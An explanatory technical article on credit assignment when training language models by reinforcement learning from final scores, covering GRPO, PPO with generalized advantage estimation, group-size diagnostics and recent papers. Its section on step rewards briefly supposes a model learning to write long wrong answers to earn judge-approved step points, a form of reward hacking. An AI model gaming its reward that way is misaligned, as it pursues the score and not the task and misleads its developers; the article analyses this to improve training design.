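# Credit assignment and denser learning signals in training language models from outcome rewards

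## How a single final score trains a language model

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a long attempt at a task raised or lowered its final result. The term is from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1961 article by Marvin Minsky for it. Credit assignment is difficult because an action may help or hurt long before any reward arrives, with many other actions in between.

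Large language models have made credit assignment a pressing problem again. Developers now train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores only the final result, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A mathematical answer may run to thousands of words before anything checks it, and a software agent may take a hundred steps before the tests run. Researchers have proposed many denser signals that distinguish the good parts of an attempt from the bad ones. It is less clear whether these signals help the model learn more from each attempt or mainly give it more scoring flaws to exploit.

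### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, called the prefix. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The only randomness is in the choice of token, because the next state is just the old prefix with that token added.

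A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the end. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, where the rollout receives its outcome reward. That score may come from a program that compares the final answer with a known one, from a suite of software tests, or from a separate model that has learned human preferences. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to continue existing documents, and the real next token serves as the right answer at every position. An outcome reward provides far less information, since a 10,000-token answer may receive only a single score of 0.

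Training from a single final score is more complicated for agents. An agent's rollout is a sequence of turns, scored only at the end. In each turn, the model writes a response, and a tool, website or test run returns output that the model does not control.

### The policy gradient

Training has to turn that one number into a change in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that fix its probabilities. The usual tool is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds his account of the subject around one general shape, which for a whole rollout reads:

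$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, s_t is the prefix before token t, a_t is the token the model chose there, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave that token. The term with ∇ is the direction to change the parameters to make the token more likely after that prefix. Ψ_t is a single number, the token's credit. The update multiplies each token's ∇ term by its credit and adds up the results, so positive credit makes a token more likely and negative credit makes it less likely.

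In the simplest version, Ψ_t is the total reward of the rollout, the same for every token. This follows from the probability of a rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of any replies from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero, which leaves the total reward multiplied by the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. Averaged over enough rollouts, this estimate points in the direction that raises the expected reward.

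Uniform credit is therefore correct on average but noisy in any single case. Schulman and colleagues point out that the noise grows with the number of actions, because each action's effect is mixed with the effects of the actions before and after it.

### Value, baseline and advantage

When scores are 0 or 1, the raw reward assigns credit poorly. A right answer makes all its tokens more likely, a wrong answer produces no update, and a success on an easy question counts as much as a success on a nearly hopeless one. The remedy is to compare the score with the expected score, which requires four definitions.

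- The **value** of a prefix, V(s), is the expected final score if the model carries on from there in its usual way.
- The **action value**, Q(s, a), is the expected final score if the model writes token a next and then carries on as usual.
- The **advantage** is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better this token is than the model's average choice at that point.
- A **baseline**, b(s), is whatever number one subtracts from the actual score before using it as credit. The value is the natural choice.

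Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its continuations from some point in a proof, and in 70% once it has written a certain next token. The value at that point is 0.4, the token's action value is 0.7, and its advantage is the difference, +0.3. For plain text, the action value is the value of the prefix with the new token added, so a token's advantage is the change it makes in the expected score. The advantages along one rollout sum to the final score minus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. Credit assignment means finding where along the rollout that difference arose.

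Subtracting a baseline might seem to tamper with the objective. It does not, as long as the baseline depends only on the prefix. The proof takes two lines, the average running over every token a that the model might write next:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$$=\; b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; b(s)\, \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

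The first line holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) make the same point for an arbitrary function of the state in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, and add that the choice of function can still greatly change the variance.

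The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate. An inaccurate baseline adds noise, but the average update still points in the right direction. The baseline must not depend on the token being evaluated or anything after it, because otherwise b cannot be factored out of the sum.

### GRPO and one worked case

Nobody knows the true value of a prefix, so every method has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second model to do this, often about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second model because it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make its predictions accurate at each token when usually only the last token receives a score.

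The replacement is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper's own training run), and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is the answer's score, G the number of answers and std their standard deviation. Every token of the answer receives this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probability of any token.

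Take eight answers to one question, three of them correct. The mean score is 0.375, so the raw advantage is +0.625 for a correct answer and −0.375 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is about 0.484, and dividing by it gives about +1.29 and −0.77. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

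Suppose one of the wrong answers is 10,000 tokens long and drops a minus sign at token 6,000. All 10,000 tokens get −0.77, including the 5,999 sound tokens before the error and the 4,000 after it, many of which may follow correctly from the false premise. Similarly, if a correct answer takes a wrong approach and then recovers, the tokens spent on the wrong approach also get +1.29.

Models still learn from this because errors in assigning credit tend to cancel across answers. If all eight answers open with the same sound step, that step receives +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, which totals zero. A step that appears in all three correct answers and two of the wrong ones totals about +2.3. This arithmetic assumes that the answers share steps and are equally long. Length matters because GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens of each answer, which gives each token in a short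 answer more weight. Long answers rarely repeat each other word for word, so much of the cancelling has to happen between similar passages, over many questions and rollouts.

GRPO's baseline also differs slightly from the one in the proof, because the group mean includes the answer's own score. Lambert shows that this hardly matters, since averaging only the other answers' scores gives an exactly unbiased estimate that differs from GRPO's by a constant factor, 8/7 in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its normalized advantage would have been about +2.65, so the division gives more weight to questions on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Some variants omit the division and so learn less from a rare success on a hard question. The choice changes how much weight each question gets,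 but credit within an answer stays uniform.

Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value model dominate current training, and that nearly all of them credit actions with the full final return. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the common practice in agent training is also to weight every token of the model's responses equally.

### How long the rollouts are

How much this matters depends on how many decisions share one score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives the length of a single reasoned answer as about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. These lengths have grown quickly. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek's 2025 update to its R1 reasoning model averaged 23,000 tokens per question on AIME, an American mathematics competition,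 up from 12,000 for the previous version.

Agents' attempts are longer still. Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, with one software-engineering setup averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Newer measurements of coding agents show similar turn counts. In *TurnCost* (2026), the median run lasted between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports about 60 tool-call turns per training attempt but only 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, because it counts only the tokens the model generated. Those are the tokens whose probabilities the update changes, so the larger totals somewhat overstate the credit assignment problem, though some 17,000 tokens over 60 turns is still a lot to train from one score.

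Some runs exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train agents that summarize their own history when it gets too long and continue from the summary. This method was used to train the open GLM-5.2 model. Each summary is another decision that needs credit. Its effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries, so, as *RECAP* (2026) argues, the final score is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality.

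Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong score, the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn answer. The estimate comes from a scaling argument, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Three ways to make the signal denser

Proposals for a denser signal do one of three quite different things, though papers often describe them in the same language.

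**(a) Estimating credit better under the same reward.** These methods keep the final score unchanged and try to work out which tokens or turns produced it. PPO does this with a value model, usually through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that mixes the value model's predictions with the actual reward. Another method restarts the model from the middle of an answer to see how often it succeeds from there. The idea comes from classical reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning trains a predictor of future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one, and uses the difference as credit for the step in between. Return decomposition, as in the 2019 method RUDDER, trains a model to predict the final return from a partial record and credits each step with the change in that prediction. Hindsight credit assignment starts from the observed outcome and reweights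 the earlier actions based on it.

These methods can still go wrong when a learned prediction replaces the actual reward, because the two-line proof covers only subtracting a baseline. An inaccurate prediction then biases the update, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples do not remove it. The objective is still the original score, though, so the mistake is in assigning credit, and a better estimate would correct it.

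**(b) Add reward for steps.** A process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, or a judge that scores each turn can add reward to the final score. This changes the total reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each approved step earns 0.1. A wrong answer with twenty approved steps then earns 2.0, while a correct answer with five earns 1.5. A model that learns perfectly from this reward will learn to write long wrong answers, and perfect credit assignment would only make it learn this sooner.

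Step rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged if each one is the change in some fixed score of the state. Andrew Ng and co-authors showed this in 1999, and Schulman and colleagues build on their result. Over a rollout, these rewards sum to a term that depends only on the starting state, provided the finished state scores zero, so they act like a baseline. Step scores from a learned model do not generally have this form. Zhang treats process reward models as a kind of credit assignment, which is accurate when their scores only divide up a fixed final reward. When training adds the scores to the final reward, the model is maximizing a different objective.

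**(c) A graded score can replace the right-or-wrong one.** A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, can give partial credit, so two failed attempts can get different scores. The model still gets only one score, at the end, and uniform credit still applies it to every token. But a rubric also changes the objective. Suppose it gives 1 to a solution, 0.8 to a tidy attempt that never reaches the solution, and 0 to an outright failure. A model that always produces the tidy attempt averages 0.8, while a model that solves 70% of its tasks and fails outright on the rest averages 0.7. Under a right-or-wrong score, the second model would rank higher. The rubric's ranking may be better for some tasks, such as writing a research report, where a mostly complete result can be useful, but usually not for building a login system, which has to work fully to be worth having.

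## Checking whether coarse credit is what limits training

Each of these changes takes work to build or compute to run, and none helps much if training is slow for another reason. Other common reasons include the model never succeeding at the task, the rollouts in each group all getting the same score, and the model's behaviour narrowing as training goes on. All of these show up in the training logs, and checking for them takes much less work and compute than training a value model.

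### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

GRPO compares rollouts of one prompt with each other, so a group with identical scores gives every token an advantage of zero. If rollouts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains at least one success and one failure is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

At a 2% success rate, a group of eight fails entirely 0.98⁸ of the time, or about 85%. GRPO learns nothing from those groups, and splitting the advantage more finely among the tokens would not help, because any share of zero is zero. The share of mixed groups depends heavily on group size:

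| Success rate | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 48% |

The last row is easy to forget, but a question the model nearly always gets right is as useless to GRPO as one it nearly always gets wrong. The average success rate can hide both problems. If the model always fails half the questions and always solves the other half, the average is 50% but no group is mixed. Logging the share of mixed groups, and counting all-fail and all-pass groups separately, would show them.

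A low success rate and a zero success rate also need different remedies. At a 2% success rate, about 80 rollouts per question would give 80% of groups both successes and failures, but at zero no group size is large enough. Telling the two apart takes many samples, since 64 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

Even mixed groups give a poor credit signal when successes are rare. If only one of n rollouts succeeds, its normalized advantage is √(n−1). In a group of eight, that is 2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. The update then depends mostly on one lucky rollout and reinforces even what it did badly. At a 5% success rate, about 83% of mixed groups of eight contain just one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32.

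### How much a single result can teach

A related argument comes from information theory, which measures how much an outcome reveals in bits. A right-or-wrong score with success probability p carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a 50% success rate and about 0.14 bits at 2%. About 80% of the 0.14 comes from the rare successes, since a success at 2% reveals 5.6 bits and a failure only 0.03.

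In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares how much information reinforcement learning and pretraining offer a model. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token offers about 3 bits. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit in total, and so does an agent's rollout of a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

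Ord notes that both figures are upper limits, and a model may fall well short of either. He also notes that a bit of information about whether the task succeeded is more useful for learning that task than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that the shortage of information will lead models to improve at what developers train them on and little else.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works very well in practice, sometimes with strong gains in ten update steps, when outcomes provide so few bits. It suggests that most of pretraining's many bits are irrelevant to the task, while the outcome's few bits all bear on it. Its main evidence is that supervised training on the model's own successful rollouts works less well, even though it draws a signal from every token. The essay is speculative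 and runs no experiment. It concedes to Ord that, because the bits are so few, reinforcement learning can only move a model a short way and needs a starting model that already succeeds at a reasonable rate.

Pu, Li and colleagues' training run, described below, used 259,200 rollouts averaging about 11,000 tokens, each scored only as right or wrong. The scores therefore carried at most 259,200 bits in total, or about 32 kilobytes, yet the model's success rate on unseen tasks rose from 23% to 80%. At most one bit per 11,000 tokens was evidently enough for that improvement, so a low bit count does not by itself show that training needs a denser signal.

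The bits argument is more useful for classifying the remedies. Better credit estimates under the same reward cannot raise the limit of one bit per rollout. They can only use more of that bit or draw on what the model learned from other rollouts. Step scores from a judge add bits, but those bits measure the judge's opinion.

### Larger groups and a steadier policy

Most researchers working on long tasks have concluded that the final score is too little to learn from. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents in *The Horizon Gap* and found throughout that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by producing step-level signals. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Explore More, Drift Less*, arguing that earlier training runs stalled because their groups were too small and their policies drifted, and that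 outcome reward is sufficient once both are fixed.

The first half of their recipe, CANOPY, deals with uniform groups. They estimate the success rate on the hardest tasks from a pilot run with the untrained model, then use the mixed-group formula to calculate a group size. They chose 32, while earlier work on the same benchmark used eight or fewer. They also kept the hardest tasks, which earlier teams had dropped as harmful, and did not limit how much the model could write in one turn.

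The second half deals with policy drift, meaning that the rollouts the model produces move away from the ones the update assumes. This is a particular danger for agents because interactive environments have few tasks, so training returns to the same ones again and again. The model gets better at a narrow set of habits and stops trying anything else. CANOPY counters this in four ways:

- A small penalty, called a KL penalty, keeps the model's token probabilities near those of the original model.
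- Each batch of rollouts serves for exactly one update, so the model never trains on rollouts from an older version of itself.
- The loss averages over all the agent's tokens together, so a long rollout counts in proportion to its length.
- The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit to pull the model toward a proxy.

The main experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B trained for 90 steps, attempting each of the 90 training tasks 32 times per step. Its average success rate on the 168 ordinary test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and to 83.2% when the trained agent could take 100 turns instead of 50. A single run at the larger limit scored 86.9%, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The untrained model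 solved only 58.9% of the tasks when given four tries at each, so training did more than make it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

Pu and colleagues then applied the same principles to software repair, training the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks. They removed every code repository that also appears in the test set, SWE-bench Verified. The share of issues resolved rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. However, the reward was not strictly right-or-wrong, because a rollout that produced no usable patch scored −0.2, while a wrong patch scored 0. Rewards can therefore differ within a group of rollouts that all fail, and CANOPY is supposed to work without such differences.

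The ablations, which retrained the AppWorld model with one setting changed, show which settings mattered most. Entropy here measures how varied the model's token choices still were at the end of training.

| Change to the recipe | Test score | Loss in points | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for tests passed | 77.7 | 1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1 | 5.4 | 0.140 |
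| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | 6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | 16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two half-batch updates per batch | 62.1 | 17.4 | 0.036 |

The two largest losses are also the hardest to interpret. The run with groups of eight trained on a quarter as many rollouts, so its loss mixes the effect of uniform groups with that of less data. Pu and colleagues call a run with equal compute the most important missing check on their claim. The half-batch run doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, and stale rollouts were only a small part of what changed. Each variant also had only one training run. The evidence that drift did damage is stronger, because the version without a KL penalty kept pace for most of training, then stalled after about step 70 as its entropy collapsed. This stall could not be seen in training reward, which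 ended above 0.93 in every variant.

An appendix reports a fourth cause of slow learning, this one unrelated to the algorithm. The environment server was silently corrupting episodes, and under a right-or-wrong reward a server crash looks the same as a failed attempt. Similar runs stalled near 47% before the team repaired the server, while comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. That difference of about 26 points is larger than any in the table.

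CANOPY makes a good case that coarse credit was not the main obstacle on AppWorld. It does not show that finer credit would have been useless there, because no variant tried it. Even the partial credit was a single score for the whole rollout. Conditions were also favourable, as the untrained model already succeeded at more than a fifth of the ordinary test tasks, and all-fail groups disappeared from training within about ten steps. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to agents that run code and get an automatic verdict.

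### Step scores where groups stay uniform

In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent for web research that proposes candidate answers while a second agent looks for evidence against them. About 66% of their training groups had no variation in reward, which they attribute to hard questions and rollouts that timed out or hit length limits. Groups of eight would give the same figure if every question had a 5% success rate, and groups of 32 would lower it to about 19%.

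Instead of enlarging the groups, they abandoned the comparison between rollouts. Each token gets a "shaped advantage" made of three scores:

$$A = \lambda_{\text{traj}}\frac{R_{\text{traj}}}{\sqrt{K}} + \lambda_{\text{seg}}R_{\text{seg}} + \lambda_{\text{turn}}R_{\text{turn}}$$

R_traj is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. K is the number of segments in the rollout, where a segment is the stretch between two summaries of the research so far. R_seg credits the segments that led to an intermediate finding, such as the identity of a person the question describes only indirectly. R_turn is a language model's rating of the turn, from harmful to critical, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The three weights sum to 1.

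This raised the average score on five search benchmarks from 61.2, with GRPO-style advantages, to 64.7. The ablations make the starvation explanation plausible. The model scored 60.5 after supervised warm-up alone and 60.1 after reinforcement learning without the step-level scores, so the outcome reward on its own did not improve the score.

The agent trained on shaped advantages also searched more, taking 27% more turns and using 30% more tokens, so part of its gain may simply reflect longer effort. The formula may encourage the extra turns because the shaped advantage, despite its name, subtracts no baseline and is never negative. Even in a rollout that fails, a turn rated neutral receives a third of the full turn score and so becomes more likely. The turn scores therefore carry the risks of any added reward, and Dou and colleagues report no run with larger groups that would show whether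 they were necessary.

### The step-level credit already inside GRPO

Besides producing mixed results, larger groups can affect how credit is divided among steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that GRPO already gives different credit to different steps whenever answers in a group begin with the same tokens.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three of eight answers are correct and that five answers, three right and two wrong, open with the same step. The update sums their five advantages to about +2.3. Scoring the step as a unit gives the same total. Its answers succeed 60% of the time against a group average of 37.5%, a normalized advantage of +0.465, which is multiplied by five because five answers share the step. In effect, the five answers are sampled continuations that give an estimate of the opening's value. After the answers diverge,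 each token gets only its own answer's score. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens, and CANOPY uses both.

Nearly every group has some overlap. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six had shared beginnings, as did all 1,100 groups of 36, though a few identical opening words were enough to count. The share of tokens inside shared beginnings grew during training, largely because the model's answers were becoming more alike. That also makes groups uniform, so the hidden credit increases as the useful variation shrinks.

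The same paper also reports a drawback. A shared step's credit is multiplied by the number of answers that share it, which can suppress a good answer that starts like several bad ones. The paper's fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by that number. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with plain GRPO when both used a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the averages were 55.8% and 48.4%, but there plain GRPO had left the model below the 51.8% it scored before training. A smaller Llama model improved slightly in one setting and not in the other. On average, the λ-GRPO runs reached their best validation score in less than half as many steps as the plain GRPO runs.

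The fix in λ-GRPO introduces some bias. The policy gradient is normally correct on average because each choice counts as often as the model makes it. Dividing by the count gives rare continuations the same weight as common ones, which encourages exploration but means the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected score.

In diagnosis, group size and precision of credit can't be treated as independent. Some of CANOPY's gain from groups of 32 may have come from better credit for shared openings, which a simple count of mixed groups would not show.

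### What lies behind the higher success rates

Coarse credit could be doing harm even if groups are mixed, the policy is stable and the success rate is rising, and the final success rate would not show it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for this harm in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by comparing individual actions before and after GRPO training.

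The researchers placed both versions of a model in the same intermediate situations and sampled 16 actions from each. In FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, they computed exactly how good each action was. In a multi-turn programming task, they scored each step's code by the share of tests it passed. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. Right after a mistake the researchers had inserted, it chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. It also finished the task more often from there, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. The training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors.

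Recovery uses up turns, so the gains from training depended on a high turn limit. With eight attempts at each FrozenLake puzzle and the full turn limit, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% and the untrained one 61.6%. At a quarter of the limit, the trained model solved slightly fewer than the untrained one, 28.7% against 30.3%.

Uniform credit would produce this pattern, because it reinforces the blunders in a successful rollout along with the recovery. In the programming task, the average quality of single steps fell during training while the final reward rose. This is fairly direct evidence of a problem that better credit could fix, but two things complicate it. The FrozenLake measure assumes perfect play after each action, whereas an advantage assumes the model's own play, and a model that is good at recovering can take riskier steps and still succeed. Zhu and colleagues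 also reduced the problem without finer credit by using BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit at random during training and tells the model how many turns remain. It gained 7.5 points on average at a quarter of the full limit and about one point at the full limit.

Of the denser signals they tested, exact step values helped on FrozenLake, especially with few turns. On a tool-calling benchmark where such values cannot be computed, PPO and a method that compares turns taken from the same state did no better than GRPO under tight limits.

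### Symptoms and remedies

The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- Scores change when the same finished rollout goes through the checker again, or failures cluster around server errors. Repair the environment first.
- A question yields no successes even in a pilot of a hundred or more rollouts. Use easier versions of the task, or more supervised training on similar material before reinforcement learning. Partial credit is another option, if it tracks real progress.
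- Most groups fail entirely, but larger samples contain some successes. Enlarge the groups for those questions, and compare the result with a small-group run that uses the same total number of rollouts.
- Most groups succeed entirely. Replace those questions with harder ones.
- Training reward is high, entropy is falling and the held-out score has stalled. Add a KL penalty, use each batch for a single update, or find more tasks.
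- The trained model beats the original only when it has many turns. Vary the turn limit during training.
- Groups are mixed, entropy is steady, the checker is reliable, and progress is still slow on long rollouts. Coarse credit is now the likeliest cause, especially if successful rollouts contain obvious mistakes that the model keeps repeating. This is the case for a better estimate of credit, starting with a value model.

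## Training a value model alongside the policy

Developers usually build PPO's value model, or critic, by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that produces a single number. The policy and the value model then train together. The policy generates rollouts, and the value model predicts the final score from each prefix. The change in prediction after each token becomes that token's credit, and the value model learns from the actual scores. Unlike GRPO, PPO can assign credit even with a single rollout per prompt. But the credit depends on how accurate the predictions are, and on long answers early predictions were so poor that PPO made models worse.

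### How GAE turns predictions into credit

Take an answer of T tokens that earns the score R at the end. The change in the prediction at token t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, where it equals R, and the value after the last token is zero. For every token but the last, δ is therefore the change in the predicted score when the token is added. With a perfect value model, this change would be the token's advantage.

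GAE gives each token its own δ plus a shrinking share of the later ones. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how fast the share shrinks:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \ldots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

Schulman and colleagues also include a discount for delayed reward, which language-model training usually switches off. Rearranging the terms gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

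$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t} R \;-\; V(s_t)$$

A token's credit is a weighted average of the later predictions and the actual score R, minus the prediction just before the token. Raising λ moves weight from the predictions to R.

Suppose a wrong answer has four steps, each treated as a single token, and the mistake is in step 2. The value model predicts 0.4 before step 1, 0.5 before step 2, and 0.1 before steps 3 and 4.

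| Step | Prediction before it | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.5 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0, the mistake gets nearly all the blame, but only because the value model's predictions are right. At λ = 1, each step gets the final score minus the prediction made before that step, so the sound first step gets almost as much blame as the mistake. As with GRPO, only many more rollouts would correct this.

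λ therefore trades noise against the value model's errors. At λ = 1, the credit includes the luck of every later token, but the value model serves only as a baseline, so its errors do not bias the update. Below 1, the credit also contains predictions made after the token, so an inaccurate value model biases it. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on simulated walking robots, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

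### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the usual PPO settings fail when answers become long. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with λ at 0.95 and a value model initialized from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers. The policy's answers soon became much shorter, and its final score on AIME problems was 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO under the same 8,000-token limit.

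Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to two faults. One is that the value model was initialized from a reward model. A reward model learns to score an answer at its last token, and it tends to score unfinished answers low because they are unfinished. A value model has to predict the score of the completed answer. When a reward model is used for this, its predictions rise as the answer nears completion, so δ tends to be positive at each token whether or not the reasoning is good. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantage against position and found that it was more inflated for earlier tokens. They conclude that this bias pushed the policy toward short answers, since the checker itself ignores length. They do not derive the link between the bias and short answers, but answer lengths stopped collapsing once they corrected the value model's initialization.

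The other fault is that the reward signal decays. The final score's weight in a token's credit is λ raised to the number of tokens still to come. At λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.006 for a token 100 places from the end and practically zero at 1,000 places. This harms the value model as well as the policy, because PPO commonly trains the value model toward a target built from the same formula. For most of a long answer, that target consists almost entirely of the value model's own later predictions, so its early errors persist.

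### Repairing the value model

The repairs make a three-step procedure. Yuan and colleagues introduced the first two steps, and a follow-up from ByteDance added the third.

1. **Pretrain the value model on a frozen policy.** Hold the policy fixed, let it write answers, and train the value model to predict each answer's actual score from every prefix. Stop when the prediction error levels off, and start the real training from that checkpoint. Yuan and colleagues saw the error fall fast at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, which they interpret as the value model learning which tokens matter. Pretraining can go on too long. After 50, 100 and 150 steps of it, the policy's early AIME scores were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%.
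2. **Use two lambdas.** Train the value model with λ = 1, so that its target at every token is simply the final score. Compute the policy's advantages with a smaller λ, which keeps them less noisy.
3. **Set the policy's λ by the length of the answer**, so that a long answer does not lose the final score as quickly as a short one.

The first two steps raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%, ahead of GRPO. Pretraining without separate lambdas reached only 29.4%, behind GRPO. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

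Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1. The scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Noise evidently hurt the policy more than a modest amount of bias did. (The 29.4% also appears as the score without separate lambdas, and two of the three other scores coincide as well, so both rows may describe a run with λ = 1 throughout.)

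However, they go too far in arguing that any value model can supply the policy's advantages, at any λ, without adding bias. Their derivation drops the prediction made before the token, which is legitimate because that prediction is a baseline. But the later predictions remain in the formula and depend on which token the policy chose, so they can add bias.

### How far the final score reaches

The follow-up is Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *VAPO*. Its formula for the third step comes from asking how far ahead GAE looks. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on sum to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that matter. A fixed λ of 0.95 looks 20 tokens ahead in an answer of any length. Making the look-ahead a fixed fraction α of the answer's length l gives

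$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha\, l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

ByteDance's team set α to 0.05. For 1,000 tokens this gives λ = 0.98 and a look-ahead of 50 tokens, and for 10,000 tokens it gives λ = 0.998 and 500 tokens. (The formula fails for answers of 20 tokens or fewer, where λ would be zero or negative.)

These values of λ look close to 1, but the final score still does not reach far. Its weight on a token d places before the end is

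$$\lambda^{d} \approx e^{-d/(\alpha l)}$$

With α = 0.05, the final score's weight is 37% for a token 5% of the answer's length from the end, 14% at 10%, and 5% at 15%. Halfway through the answer, it is less than 1 in 20,000. The final score therefore acts directly on roughly the last 5% of the answer, and earlier tokens depend on the value model.

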